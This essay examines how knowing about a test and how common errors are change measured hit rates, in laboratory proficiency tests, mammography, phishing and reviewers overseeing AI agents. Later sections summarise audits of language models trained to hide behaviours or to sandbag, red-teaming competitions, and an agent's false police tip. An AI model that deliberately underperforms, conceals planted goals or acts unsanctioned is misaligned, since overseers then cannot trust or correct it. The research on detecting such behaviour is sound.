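Lijo studied the checking of AI drafts, but with an AI model as the reviewer. It could check nine figures in each brief against company filings, and its instructions specified the costs of checking and of missing an error. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. It missed these errors because it checked fewer figures, as the model of early stopping predicts.

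When told the true rate, the AI reviewer checked more as errors became more common, but it switched almost abruptly between checking nothing and checking everything. Lijo's formula predicts a gradual change. People may behave differently from both, because they get tired and aren't given an exact cost for each missed error. The experiment is still a useful warning for organisations that have one AI system check another, because the error rate stated in the instructions can determine whether any checking happens.

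### How precisely 300 items measure a hit rate

Researchers have a practical reason for including many errors, because a hit rate depends only on the faulty items. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 summaries and catches two-thirds of the faults:

| Prevalence | Faulty items | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Items needed for 96 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 100 | 59% to 74% | 192 |
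| 5% | 15 | 10 | 38% to 88% | 1,920 |
| 1% | 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% | 9,600 |

The intervals are exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson). The last column uses the 96 observations needed for a margin of 10 points when the hit rate is near 50%. At two minutes per summary, 9,600 summaries would take one reviewer 320 hours.

At 1% prevalence, a set of 300 summaries contains three faults on average, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who catches only half of all faults has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. If faults occur at random, about one reviewer in 20 will receive a set with no faults, and so will have no hit rate.

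A study with 150 faults avoids this uncertainty, but its narrow interval applies only to work in which faults are as common as they were in the study. In the road-hazard experiment, viewers detected 82% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 60% when hazards were rare. With 150 hazards, the margin around the 82% would be about 6 points either way, so the interval would exclude 60%.

Researchers can keep prevalence realistic by spreading the work across more people. At 1% prevalence, 32 reviewers with 300 summaries each would together see about 96 faults. That is enough to estimate the group's average hit rate, but not to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. The margin of error will be wider than 10 points if reviewers differ greatly in ability.

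## Announced and unannounced checks at work

Another way to keep faults realistically rare is to hide a few test items in people's ordinary work. The staff then have their usual tools, deadlines and managers, and whoever planted the items knows the right answers. Some organisations also test staff openly with similar items. Comparing the results of the hidden and open tests comes closer than any laboratory experiment to measuring how differently people perform in a study and in their ordinary work.

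### Disguised samples in medical laboratories

Medical and forensic laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it already knows. In an open test, the staff know the sample is a test, while in a blind test, the sample looks like one from a real patient or a real piece of evidence.

Laboratory staff can take extra care with a sample they know is a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure test samples several times and report the average, but measure ordinary samples only once. Averaging four measurements halves the random error, so the test can make a laboratory look twice as precise as it is in daily work. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping all other work to concentrate on the test.

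From 1973 to 1981, researchers sent disguised urine samples to 13 American drug-testing laboratories, 100 a year to each. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) reported the results in *Crisis in Drug Testing*. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing the drug ranged from 11% to 94% for barbiturates, from 0% to 100% for cocaine and from 5% to 100% for morphine. No laboratory wrongly reported any of these drugs in more than 10% of the samples without it. From 1979 to 1981, the laboratories did better on open tests than on blind ones. Their blind results did not improve significantly over the years.

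Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, reviewed this and other comparisons. The gap was often huge in the early ones and small in the later ones:

| Samples | Correct on open tests | Correct on blind tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36% to 60% |
| Drugs in urine, 1987 (open) and 1989 (blind) | 99.2% | 97% |
| HIV, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |

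In another early comparison, laboratories scored 27 percentage points lower on blind tests than on mailed tests. Peterson and Gaensslen presume that better technology and higher standards later closed most of the gap. Laboratories that are already nearly perfect can't improve much when they know they are being tested, just as a warning could do little to help reviewers find code flaws that most of them already caught.

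Overall accuracy can also hide a change in misses. In the second row of the table, accuracy fell by only about two points, but the false-negative rate roughly tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%. The two tests were two years apart, so something other than disguise may explain the rise.

In the best-controlled comparison, each laboratory received one part of a real HIV specimen as a patient's sample and another part as an open test. Among 6,967 pairs, the laboratories made errors on only the blind part in 14, on only the open part in 9 and on both parts in 2. A difference at least as large as 14 to 9 would occur by chance about 40% of the time. For a routine test that either works or doesn't, knowing about the check seems to make little difference.

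An average can also hide a few laboratories that do much better when they know they are being tested. In a study of blood lead testing, most of the 22 laboratories did about equally well on the open and blind tests. But six scored above 80% on the open test, so a regulator using only open tests would have passed them. On the blind test all six scored below 80%, and two of them dropped by more than 35 points.

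This can happen even if the staff aren't careless. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, tested 50 commercial laboratories both openly and blind. They and other researchers suggested that laboratories may use a cheaper, less sensitive method when a request doesn't name the drug to look for. If so, the open test measures a procedure that ordinary samples never get. Similarly, an insurance reviewer might check every quotation against the doctor's letter during an audit but only skim the summaries for the rest of the year.

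Blind tests also cover more of the work. Several studies in the review found few analytical errors in blind samples but a number of lost reports, clerical mistakes and mix-ups, which open tests tend to miss. Peterson and Gaensslen ran into similar problems when they arranged ten disguised DNA cases for crime laboratories. One laboratory recognised its case as a test, another never finished its case because of a backlog, and a third case failed because of a misunderstanding with the police. They estimated that a blind test costs 7 to 50 times as much as an open one.

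### Disguised evidence in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that the center's quality staff first studied how evidence reaches each section, from toxicology to fingerprints, and then made up cases to match. In one count, analysts had recognised only 51 of 901 completed test cases, or about 6%.

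*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, so they look perfect on those figures alone.

However, they could also answer "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts if the marks are too poor to support a decision. They did so for 119 of the 386 pairs from the same gun (31%) and 106 of the 143 pairs from different guns (74%), or 43% of all 529 pairs. The published figure is 40.3%, apparently because its denominator includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison. If a hit means recognising that two items came from different guns, the hit rate was only 26%.

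Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult, so the examiners were probably right to be cautious in many of these answers. The commercial open tests contain few such items, and their agreed answers are typically a match or an exclusion, so they seldom show what examiners do with poor evidence. Because nobody gave Houston's examiners the same bullets openly, the results can't show how much a warning would have changed their answers.

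The examiners know that the programme exists, since Neuman and colleagues say it gives them more confidence in court. Any extra care this produces doesn't distort Houston's results as long as the tests continue, because expecting a hidden test is then part of the job. But the results would be misleading if a laboratory without such a programme relied on them.

### Known cancers in routine mammogram reading

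Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Their experiment came unusually close to measuring the full difference between how radiologists perform in a study and in the field. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, each with a fictitious name and record. Fourteen radiologists shared these cases, and none reported recognising one as out of place. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

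| | Ordinary work | Known study session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The hit rate in the session was 18 points higher than at work. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. So people from the same practice could see these cancers.

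Signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d-prime) of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the session, and a criterion of about 0.2 at work and −0.3 in the session. Most of the extra hits are therefore associated with a greater readiness to recall women, though the radiologists may also have been better at telling the images apart in the session. These estimates are rough. Only one radiologist read each case at work, so the 30% is based on 50 readings, and the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

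Prevalence, setting and awareness of the study changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Evans and colleagues argue that prevalence was the cause, since motivation should have been higher when the patients seemed real. They say they couldn't separate the causes because clinic staff would notice at once if half the mammograms showed cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal images.

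The radiologists had some warning at work too. All had consented to take part in a study, and anyone who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case learned that it was planted. The warning was weak, because each radiologist saw only about seven planted cases in nine months, but it may have made the 30% figure slightly too low.

The contrast is more extreme for chest scans taken for other reasons. According to *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT*, the original reports missed 64% of 84 breast cancers that were visible in retrospect. Three radiologists who reread the scans knowing that the patients later had breast cancer were 81% to 90% accurate. But the first readers had been asked about something else, so the difference mostly reflects the benefit of knowing where to look.

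### When people do better at work

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found the opposite of Evans and colleagues. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Their decisions about whether to recall the women were significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and varied less between radiologists. If this is typical, a study can make overseers look worse than they are, even though they know that they are being tested and that the set contains extra cancers.

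One possible reason is that readers had more help in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists in that study had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. In an earlier study with a similar result, clinical readers had additional ultrasound and magnified images. Soh and colleagues therefore gave ten expert readers the same information both times. Each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work, including about ten cancers they had found and up to ten they had missed.

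This time the readers did as well in the test as in the clinic, or somewhat better. Of 15 comparisons between a reader's clinical and test results, four showed a significant difference in overall accuracy, all in favour of the test. The hit rate also tended to be higher in the test, but not significantly.

The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases could produce such a rise without any extra vigilance. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of finding each of a set of equally difficult cancers, both in the clinic and in a test. The researchers pick ten that she found in the clinic and ten that she missed, so her clinical hit rate on these cases is 50%. When she reads them again, she should find about 80%, because she missed the ten by chance and would probably find most of them the second time. Real missed cancers are harder than average, so the rise would be smaller in practice, but it would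 still look like an effect of being tested.

A different choice of cases can make readers' performance in the clinic look better than it was. If hospital records contain mainly the cancers a reader found, because the ones she missed never came to light, she is likely to do worse when she rereads those cases. Any comparison built from people's past decisions has this problem. Planting cases whose answers are known, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids it.

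Soh and colleagues also found that agreement between clinic and test readings was almost as high as between two test readings by the same person, but it dropped when readers couldn't see a woman's earlier mammograms. Location seems to matter much less than this context. In *Radiologist Self-training*, radiologists who worked through known test sets at their own clinic did about as well as those who did so at a workshop.

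Signal detection theory gives a sense of how much context can add. If two sources of evidence are independent and a reviewer combines them as well as possible, her sensitivity is:

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Suppose an insurance reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 from the text of a summary alone, and her memory of the claimant's earlier claims would alone give her a d′ of 1.0. Together they give 1.8. With a criterion of 0.5, her hit rate rises from 60% to 66% and her false-alarm rate falls from 11% to 8%. A study that gives her summaries about strangers removes this advantage. If a warning in the study then raised her hit rate by six points, it would match her hit rate at work, but only by coincidence.

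Higher stakes can raise or lower the hit rate. A miss is more serious with a real patient, which should lower a radiologist's criterion for recall. But Australian screening standards also set readers a target of recalling no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones, so false alarms have consequences in the clinic that they lack in a test. Soh and colleagues considered this difference as an explanation for the higher hit rate in their test, but noted that it should also have produced more false alarms, which it did not.

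These studies don't justify subtracting a fixed amount from every test result. Evans and colleagues provide the more direct evidence about rare errors in unannounced work, while the laboratory effect reported in 2008 is a reason for caution about any study that removes people's usual tools. Most studies of AI oversight both make errors common and give participants an unfamiliar screen.

### Airport checkpoints and phishing emails

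In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners therefore caught about 4% of the attempts, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. This is alarming, but the testers knew how checkpoints work, so they were probably harder to catch than a traveller who has forgotten about a knife. Without an announced version of the same test, nobody can say how much better the screeners would have done if they had expected it.

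Airports also use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. Screeners know this happens but not when, so they are always under a general warning. The pictures also make weapons appear far more often than they otherwise would. Screeners may become good at spotting the kinds of weapon in the software's library, but their hit rate for those may not apply to unusual weapons.

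Researchers have tested the same phishing emails on people who were asked to look for suspicious emails and people who weren't. *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, by Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), used 84 fake phishing emails from an earlier field experiment. In that experiment, 158 people who didn't know the study was about phishing received one email a day for 21 days, and a browser plug-in recorded whether they clicked the link. In the laboratory, 97 students then rated emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The emails that had fooled more people at home also looked safer to the students.

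The laboratory task therefore has some relative validity, in the sense used for driving simulators, because it can help show which emails are more dangerous, though not how many people will fall for them. The students knew that they were judging suspiciousness, and half of their 160 emails were phishing, compared with an estimated 1 in 392 in real life. Different people took part in the two settings, and the laboratory task measured ratings rather than clicks. Hakim and colleagues warn that people who expect phishing may use different mental processes than they do in their own inbox. The experiment in which informed participants handled phishing emails better gives this some support.

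Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, observed 14 university employees at their own desks. They knew she was watching but not that one of the emails, apparently from their professor, was fake. In this small group, people tended to respond unsafely if they had been expecting such a request or felt pressed for time. A laboratory task with an invented inbox can hardly reproduce either condition. The people around them could also help them detect the fake, but few studies allow participants to ask a colleague.

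The people who fell for the email told nobody, so the employer would not have learned of the attack from them. Distler also reviews reasons to distrust the click rates from unannounced tests. An employer can raise or lower the rate almost at will by making the email more or less convincing. After enough tests, employees come to expect them, and those who suspect a test may click out of curiosity, or leave a suspicious email unreported because they assume that the IT department sent it.

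### What the records of deployed AI can show

AI agents produce detailed logs of what people approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. It said the many prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That may well be true, but the 93% doesn't prove it, because approving almost all the requests would be right if almost all of them were harmless.

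An approval rate is not a miss rate unless the number of real errors is known. Each of the following cases has 1,000 requests, of which the user approves 930 and rejects 70:

| Harmful requests | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 10% |

The most that an approval rate can provide is a ceiling. If p is the share of requests that are harmful:

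hit rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / p

With an approval rate of 93%, reviewers could catch every harmful request only if no more than 7% of requests were harmful. If 20% were harmful, they could catch at most 35% of them.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, so a fall in manual approvals need not mean less oversight. The number of requests per hour is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's workload, since someone with few requests may be following several agents at once, and someone with many may be clicking through them without reading.

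To count the errors, someone has to read what the agents did, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had a human label for the decisive mistake, the AI annotator placed the error's origin earlier than the human label did. An overseer who objected at the later step might count as having caught the error or as having missed it for most of the run, depending on which label is used.

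In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The agents were overseeing one another, so these figures don't measure how often a person would have noticed, but they suggest that many errors can be found in the logs. Because Wang and colleagues chose only runs that failed, their sample doesn't show what share of all runs contain an error.

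Incident reports have a similar gap. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Detecting and reporting this took two months, which the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune. The case shows that such an action can go unnoticed for weeks, but it can't be used to calculate a hit rate because nobody knows how many similar actions went undiscovered.

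Long delays also make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose an organisation's agents cause ten incidents a month and each takes two months to be reported. About 20 incidents are then unreported at any time. If the organisation doubles its use of agents, that number rises to 40 before the first additional report arrives.

An organisation can estimate its own miss rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of what its reviewers approved. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, reviewers rejected 70 and approved 930. If 30 of the rejected requests were harmful, and auditors found four harmful ones (2%) in a sample of 200 approved requests, then reviewers missed about 19 in all and caught 30 out of 49, a hit rate of 61%. With only four misses in the sample, however, the hit rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 85%.

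Planting harmless test requests would take less work, because the organisation would know the right answers in advance. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as a routine audit for radiologists. For AI agents, the planted requests would have to be rare, varied and similar to the agent's real mistakes. Otherwise reviewers would learn to recognise them, as one crime laboratory recognised its disguised DNA case.

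## What AI oversight and red-teaming studies tell their participants

An organisation that has not measured its own reviewers has to rely on published studies of people overseeing AI. What participants in those studies knew affects whether the results can show that people can find a flaw when they look for it, or that they will find it during ordinary use, when they are busy with something else and have no particular reason to look.

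### Finding a flaw on purpose and noticing it in use

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. It usually needs only the first claim. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, describes competitions in which people attack real models. In one, run by the company Gray Swan, participants tried to hijack 13 leading models. Participants in these competitions look for flaws, as real attackers do, so hiding the purpose would make the exercise less realistic.

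A red team needs only one success. If each of 100 attackers independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A competition among them would correctly show that the weakness exists and that people can find it. But a lone overseer with the same ability who looked just as hard would have only a 5% chance of finding it.

Human oversight depends on the second claim. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot replace this oversight, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. Overseers will therefore meet faults that no instruction has described, and a hit rate from people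 who were looking for a known fault will probably overestimate how often overseers catch them.

Studies that forewarn participants can still provide evidence about real-world use, especially when their hit rates are low. If people miss a fault while looking for it, people who aren't looking will usually miss it too, unless they have tools or background knowledge that were unavailable in the study.

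### Studies that withheld their purpose

Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* did not know the study's focus. In its oversight tasks, they watched recordings of the agent Operator, each showing a website with one manipulation. Letting the video play on counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The share who avoided the manipulation ranged from 25%, for a page that made people think they had to register, to 100%, for nine of the 16 designs.

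The average avoidance rate across the 16 designs is about 85%, which is surprisingly high given that overseers reported noticing no manipulation two-thirds of the time. Much of this is probably due to Operator. In earlier tests without a human overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, only those five tested the overseers, who avoided them 54% of the time on average. That is still better than the 33% for participants who faced the same five designs while doing the tasks themselves.

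Every website contained a manipulation, so the study has no false-alarm rate. That rate would be particularly useful because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and they might have ended many harmless tasks for the same reason.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, used a cover story to hide the purpose of their study. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, believed they were evaluating a new cybersecurity chatbot while setting up a work laptop. For the first three tasks, the chatbot gave good advice. The researchers then secretly replaced it with one that gave bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it, and three (20%) followed none.

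Many more people doubted the advice than refused to follow it. Participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases with a usable rating (61%) and the good one in 8 of 42 (19%). Five of those eight cases concerned screen locks, for which the supposedly good chatbot sometimes suggested a delay of 30 minutes or more, so some of the distrust was justified. The researchers also used people's actions to classify some of the neutral ratings, so the measure of distrust partly depends on whether people followed the advice.

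This study may make people look worse at spotting bad advice than they are. Participants could not search the internet, and the instructions for each task told them to consult the chatbot. The password task ended by asking for a secure password "based on the advice of the AI chatbot". Participants who ignored the chatbot may have felt they were failing the task. Withholding a warning is therefore not enough to make a study realistic.

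The largest of these experiments showed each participant only one error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed this grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct, and the exercise deserved either an 8 or a 2.

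When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.58 points with the label "AI" and 1.38 points with the label "colleague". When the work deserved a 2, the label made no reliable difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 22%, based on an estimate of 0.30 points that adjusts for differences between teachers. The plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

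The average gap doesn't show how many teachers noticed the error, because a teacher who gave a 6 or a 7 may have noticed it and corrected only part of it. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or raised it to 8, a gap of 1.58 would mean that 53% kept the AI's grade, and a gap of 1.38 would mean that 46% kept the colleague's.

No teacher could learn from an earlier wrong grade, so this experiment resembles a surprise trial, but its main text does not state what the survey told teachers about errors. The list of correct answers also nearly gave them the fair grade. Goulas and colleagues say the design isolates people's reluctance to overrule an AI, rather than how well they oversee one when the right answer is unclear. All the proposed grades were wrong, so the experiment also can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one.

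In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that telling people that AI can be wrong isn't enough. She may be right, but the experiment did not compare teachers who were given this warning with teachers who weren't.

### Studies that asked people to judge each answer

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught between 39% and 65% of the web agent's wrong answers and recognised 83% to 100% of the correct ones.

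In a third study, 12 new participants also judged whether answers were correct. Each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers in the existing display and four in a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73% with the existing display and 77% with the new one.

Judging by the published averages, the new display did not help people find more errors. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the old display and none with the new one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

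Across both displays, participants caught 26 of 48 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 48 correct ones. The standard formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.8. When half the answers are wrong and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is zero, which would have raised the hit rate to about 82%. So participants were too trusting even though they knew they had to look for errors. Perhaps they expected fewer errors than there were.

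People may be even more trusting in everyday use. Participants could browse the web freely, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they would not put in that much effort in everyday life. Even the comparison between the displays may not carry over to everyday use. Similarly, the collision alert in the Swedish simulator helped only drivers who had already experienced the emergency.

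### Choosing between two answers

Earlier research on debate and critique also relied on people who were looking for faults. In a typical debate experiment, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows that one side is wrong decides which is right. In a critique experiment, an AI system points out possible faults in a piece of work, which can show people exactly where to look, and researchers test whether this helps them evaluate it.

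Choosing between a right and a wrong answer is much easier than noticing a rare wrong answer shown alone. The chance of choosing correctly equals the area under the ROC curve, so a judge with a sensitivity of 1 would be right 76% of the time. If she saw one answer at a time, only 5% were wrong, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, her best criterion would flag less than 1% of the wrong answers, as in the earlier calculation for subtle errors. The 76% is a good measure of whether debate helps people choose, which such experiments set out to test, but it is not a hit rate for oversight.

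*Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to test methods of auditing AI models. One team trains a model to behave harmfully, and another team has to pick it out from two models, so guessing would be right half the time. For one type of neural network, an auditing method that used hints from the first team identified the harmful model every time. For language models, the effective methods also needed hints about the kind of input that caused the harmful behaviour. These results apply to an auditor who already has a fairly specific suspicion.

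### Auditing models for a planted flaw

Other audits present one model at a time. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. Several of their auditing methods come from Marks and colleagues (2025). One is to have the model write the user's next message, where it may reveal something it would hide in its own replies.

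The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told to identify the planted behaviour. At the end of each run, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show what the auditor would do with a model that had none. The auditor always had to name ten behaviours, so it would presumably have named ten for that model too. This matters little for comparing auditing tools, the benchmark's main purpose, but it would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether a new model was safe to release.

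The type of flaw also affects how often auditors find it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. When it had only chat-style tools, it did better on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained five models. Some deliberately underperformed on tests (known as sandbagging), while others were harmless decoys. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

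*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is unusually clear about what the second team knew. Its members were not allowed to learn which models were sandbagging or how the first team had trained them, and they had to report any leak. They also could not use comparisons between the five models as evidence, because the models might share artificial similarities that would not be available to someone testing a single unknown model. This rule addresses a problem that also affects human oversight studies, where participants can learn what planted errors look like.

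The LessWrong post *auditing games for sandbagging paper* reports that the team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the second phase, it caught one of the two sandbagging models. Of the other three, it cleared one decoy and wrongly flagged two. Five models are too few to give precise hit or false-alarm rates, but the false alarms show that people looking for a hidden flaw can find one that isn't there.

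The decoys also showed that one of the methods is much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test restored its full performance every time, but harmless models improved too. Without decoys, a jump in performance after training would have looked like a perfect sign of sandbagging.

### The designs side by side

| Study | What researchers told participants | Share of faulty items | Faults per person | Detection | False alarms |
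|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, oversight tasks | To oversee a web agent; nothing about manipulation | 100% | 8 | Avoided 25% to 100%, depending on the design | Not reported; no clean tasks |
| Lit and colleagues | That they were evaluating a new chatbot | 40% | 2 | 3 of 15 people followed none of the bad advice | Distrusted good advice 19% of the time |
| Goulas and colleagues | Not stated | 100% | 1 | No rate; average distance from the fair grade | Not reported; no correct grades |
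| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | To decide whether each answer was correct; number of errors not stated | 67% | 6 | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | 0% to 17% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The same | 50% | 4 | 54% | 4% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (AI auditor) | To identify the planted behaviour | 100% | 1 per run | 22% to 58%, depending on the tools | Not reported; no clean models |
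| AI Security Institute, second phase | To work out which models were sandbagging | 2 of 5 | 2 per team | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Detection rates from different studies are not directly comparable. People who knew nothing about manipulation avoided it about 85% of the time, while people who knew they had to judge answers caught 54% of the wrong ones. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that forewarning makes people worse at detection.

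The studies measured different outcomes, including whether participants avoided a trap, refused advice or rejected an answer. Their participants also differed in expertise. The teachers averaged about 20 years of experience, while the chatbot study excluded experts. Even within the dark-pattern study, the avoidance rate varied by as much as 75 points depending on the type of manipulation.

### What an 80% hit rate would mean in use

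Suppose that reviewers in a study knew they were looking for harmful actions by an AI agent and caught 80% of them. A company then lets the agent take 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The result depends on how well its own reviewers do:

| Hit rate in use | Harmful actions that pass | Chance of catching all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 40% | 6 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 7 | less than 0.001% |

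If the company accepts the 80% figure, it will expect 2 harmful actions to pass. If the true rate is 30%, 7 will pass. The 30% is only an assumption. A drop of 40 points, as large as the effect of the security instruction in code review, would let 6 pass, and a drop of 10 points would let 3 pass.

The last column assumes that catches are independent. If a single harmful action could destroy the company's customer database, even an 80% hit rate is far too low, because the reviewers would miss at least one of the ten about 89% of the time. The company would need another safeguard whether or not the study inflated the rate. The inflation matters more for frequent but limited harm, such as mistaken refunds, because the losses grow in proportion to the number of misses.

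False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags at the company. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions. In a study where half the actions are harmful, about 89% of their flags are correct. Among the company's 1,000 actions, the same reviewers would raise 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so only about 7% of their flags would be correct. They might reasonably become hesitant to flag anything, which would lower the hit rate further.

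The study's result would still be useful to the company. If forewarned people catch 80% of harmful actions, the agent's records evidently contain enough information to recognise most of them. A low catch rate in actual use would then suggest that reviewers aren't looking for harmful actions or don't know what to look for, and the company could give them more time or better instructions. If forewarned people catch only 30%, reminders to be careful are unlikely to help much, and the company should first give reviewers better information or find better reviewers.

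### What a report should disclose

To judge whether a hit rate applies to people looking for errors or to people at work, a reader needs to know:

- the exact wording of the recruitment notice, consent form, instructions and any question that followed each item
- whether participants knew that there were errors, and if so, how many and of what kind
- whether practice rounds contained errors, and whether participants learned if their answers were right
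- the share of faulty items, the number of faults each person saw, and the hit rate for each person's first fault
- what counted as detection, such as expressing doubt, describing the fault, rejecting the output or correcting it
- the false-alarm rate, or a plain statement that there were no sound items
- separate hit rates for each kind of fault, with the number of cases
- participants' experience, time and tools, and how these differ from those of real overseers
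- how many participants guessed the purpose, and when
- for an audit, what hints the auditors had, how many guesses they could make, and whether any of the models were harmless

Researchers who want to support both claims could also begin with one surprise error before announcing the rest, as in the paired design.

A disclosure can be short. One for the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could read: "Twelve employees of a technology firm, all with some experience of AI agents, judged eight answers each, four of them wrong. They knew their job was to decide whether each answer was correct. They could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. They caught 26 of 48 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 48 correct ones. We did not test people who had no reason to check."
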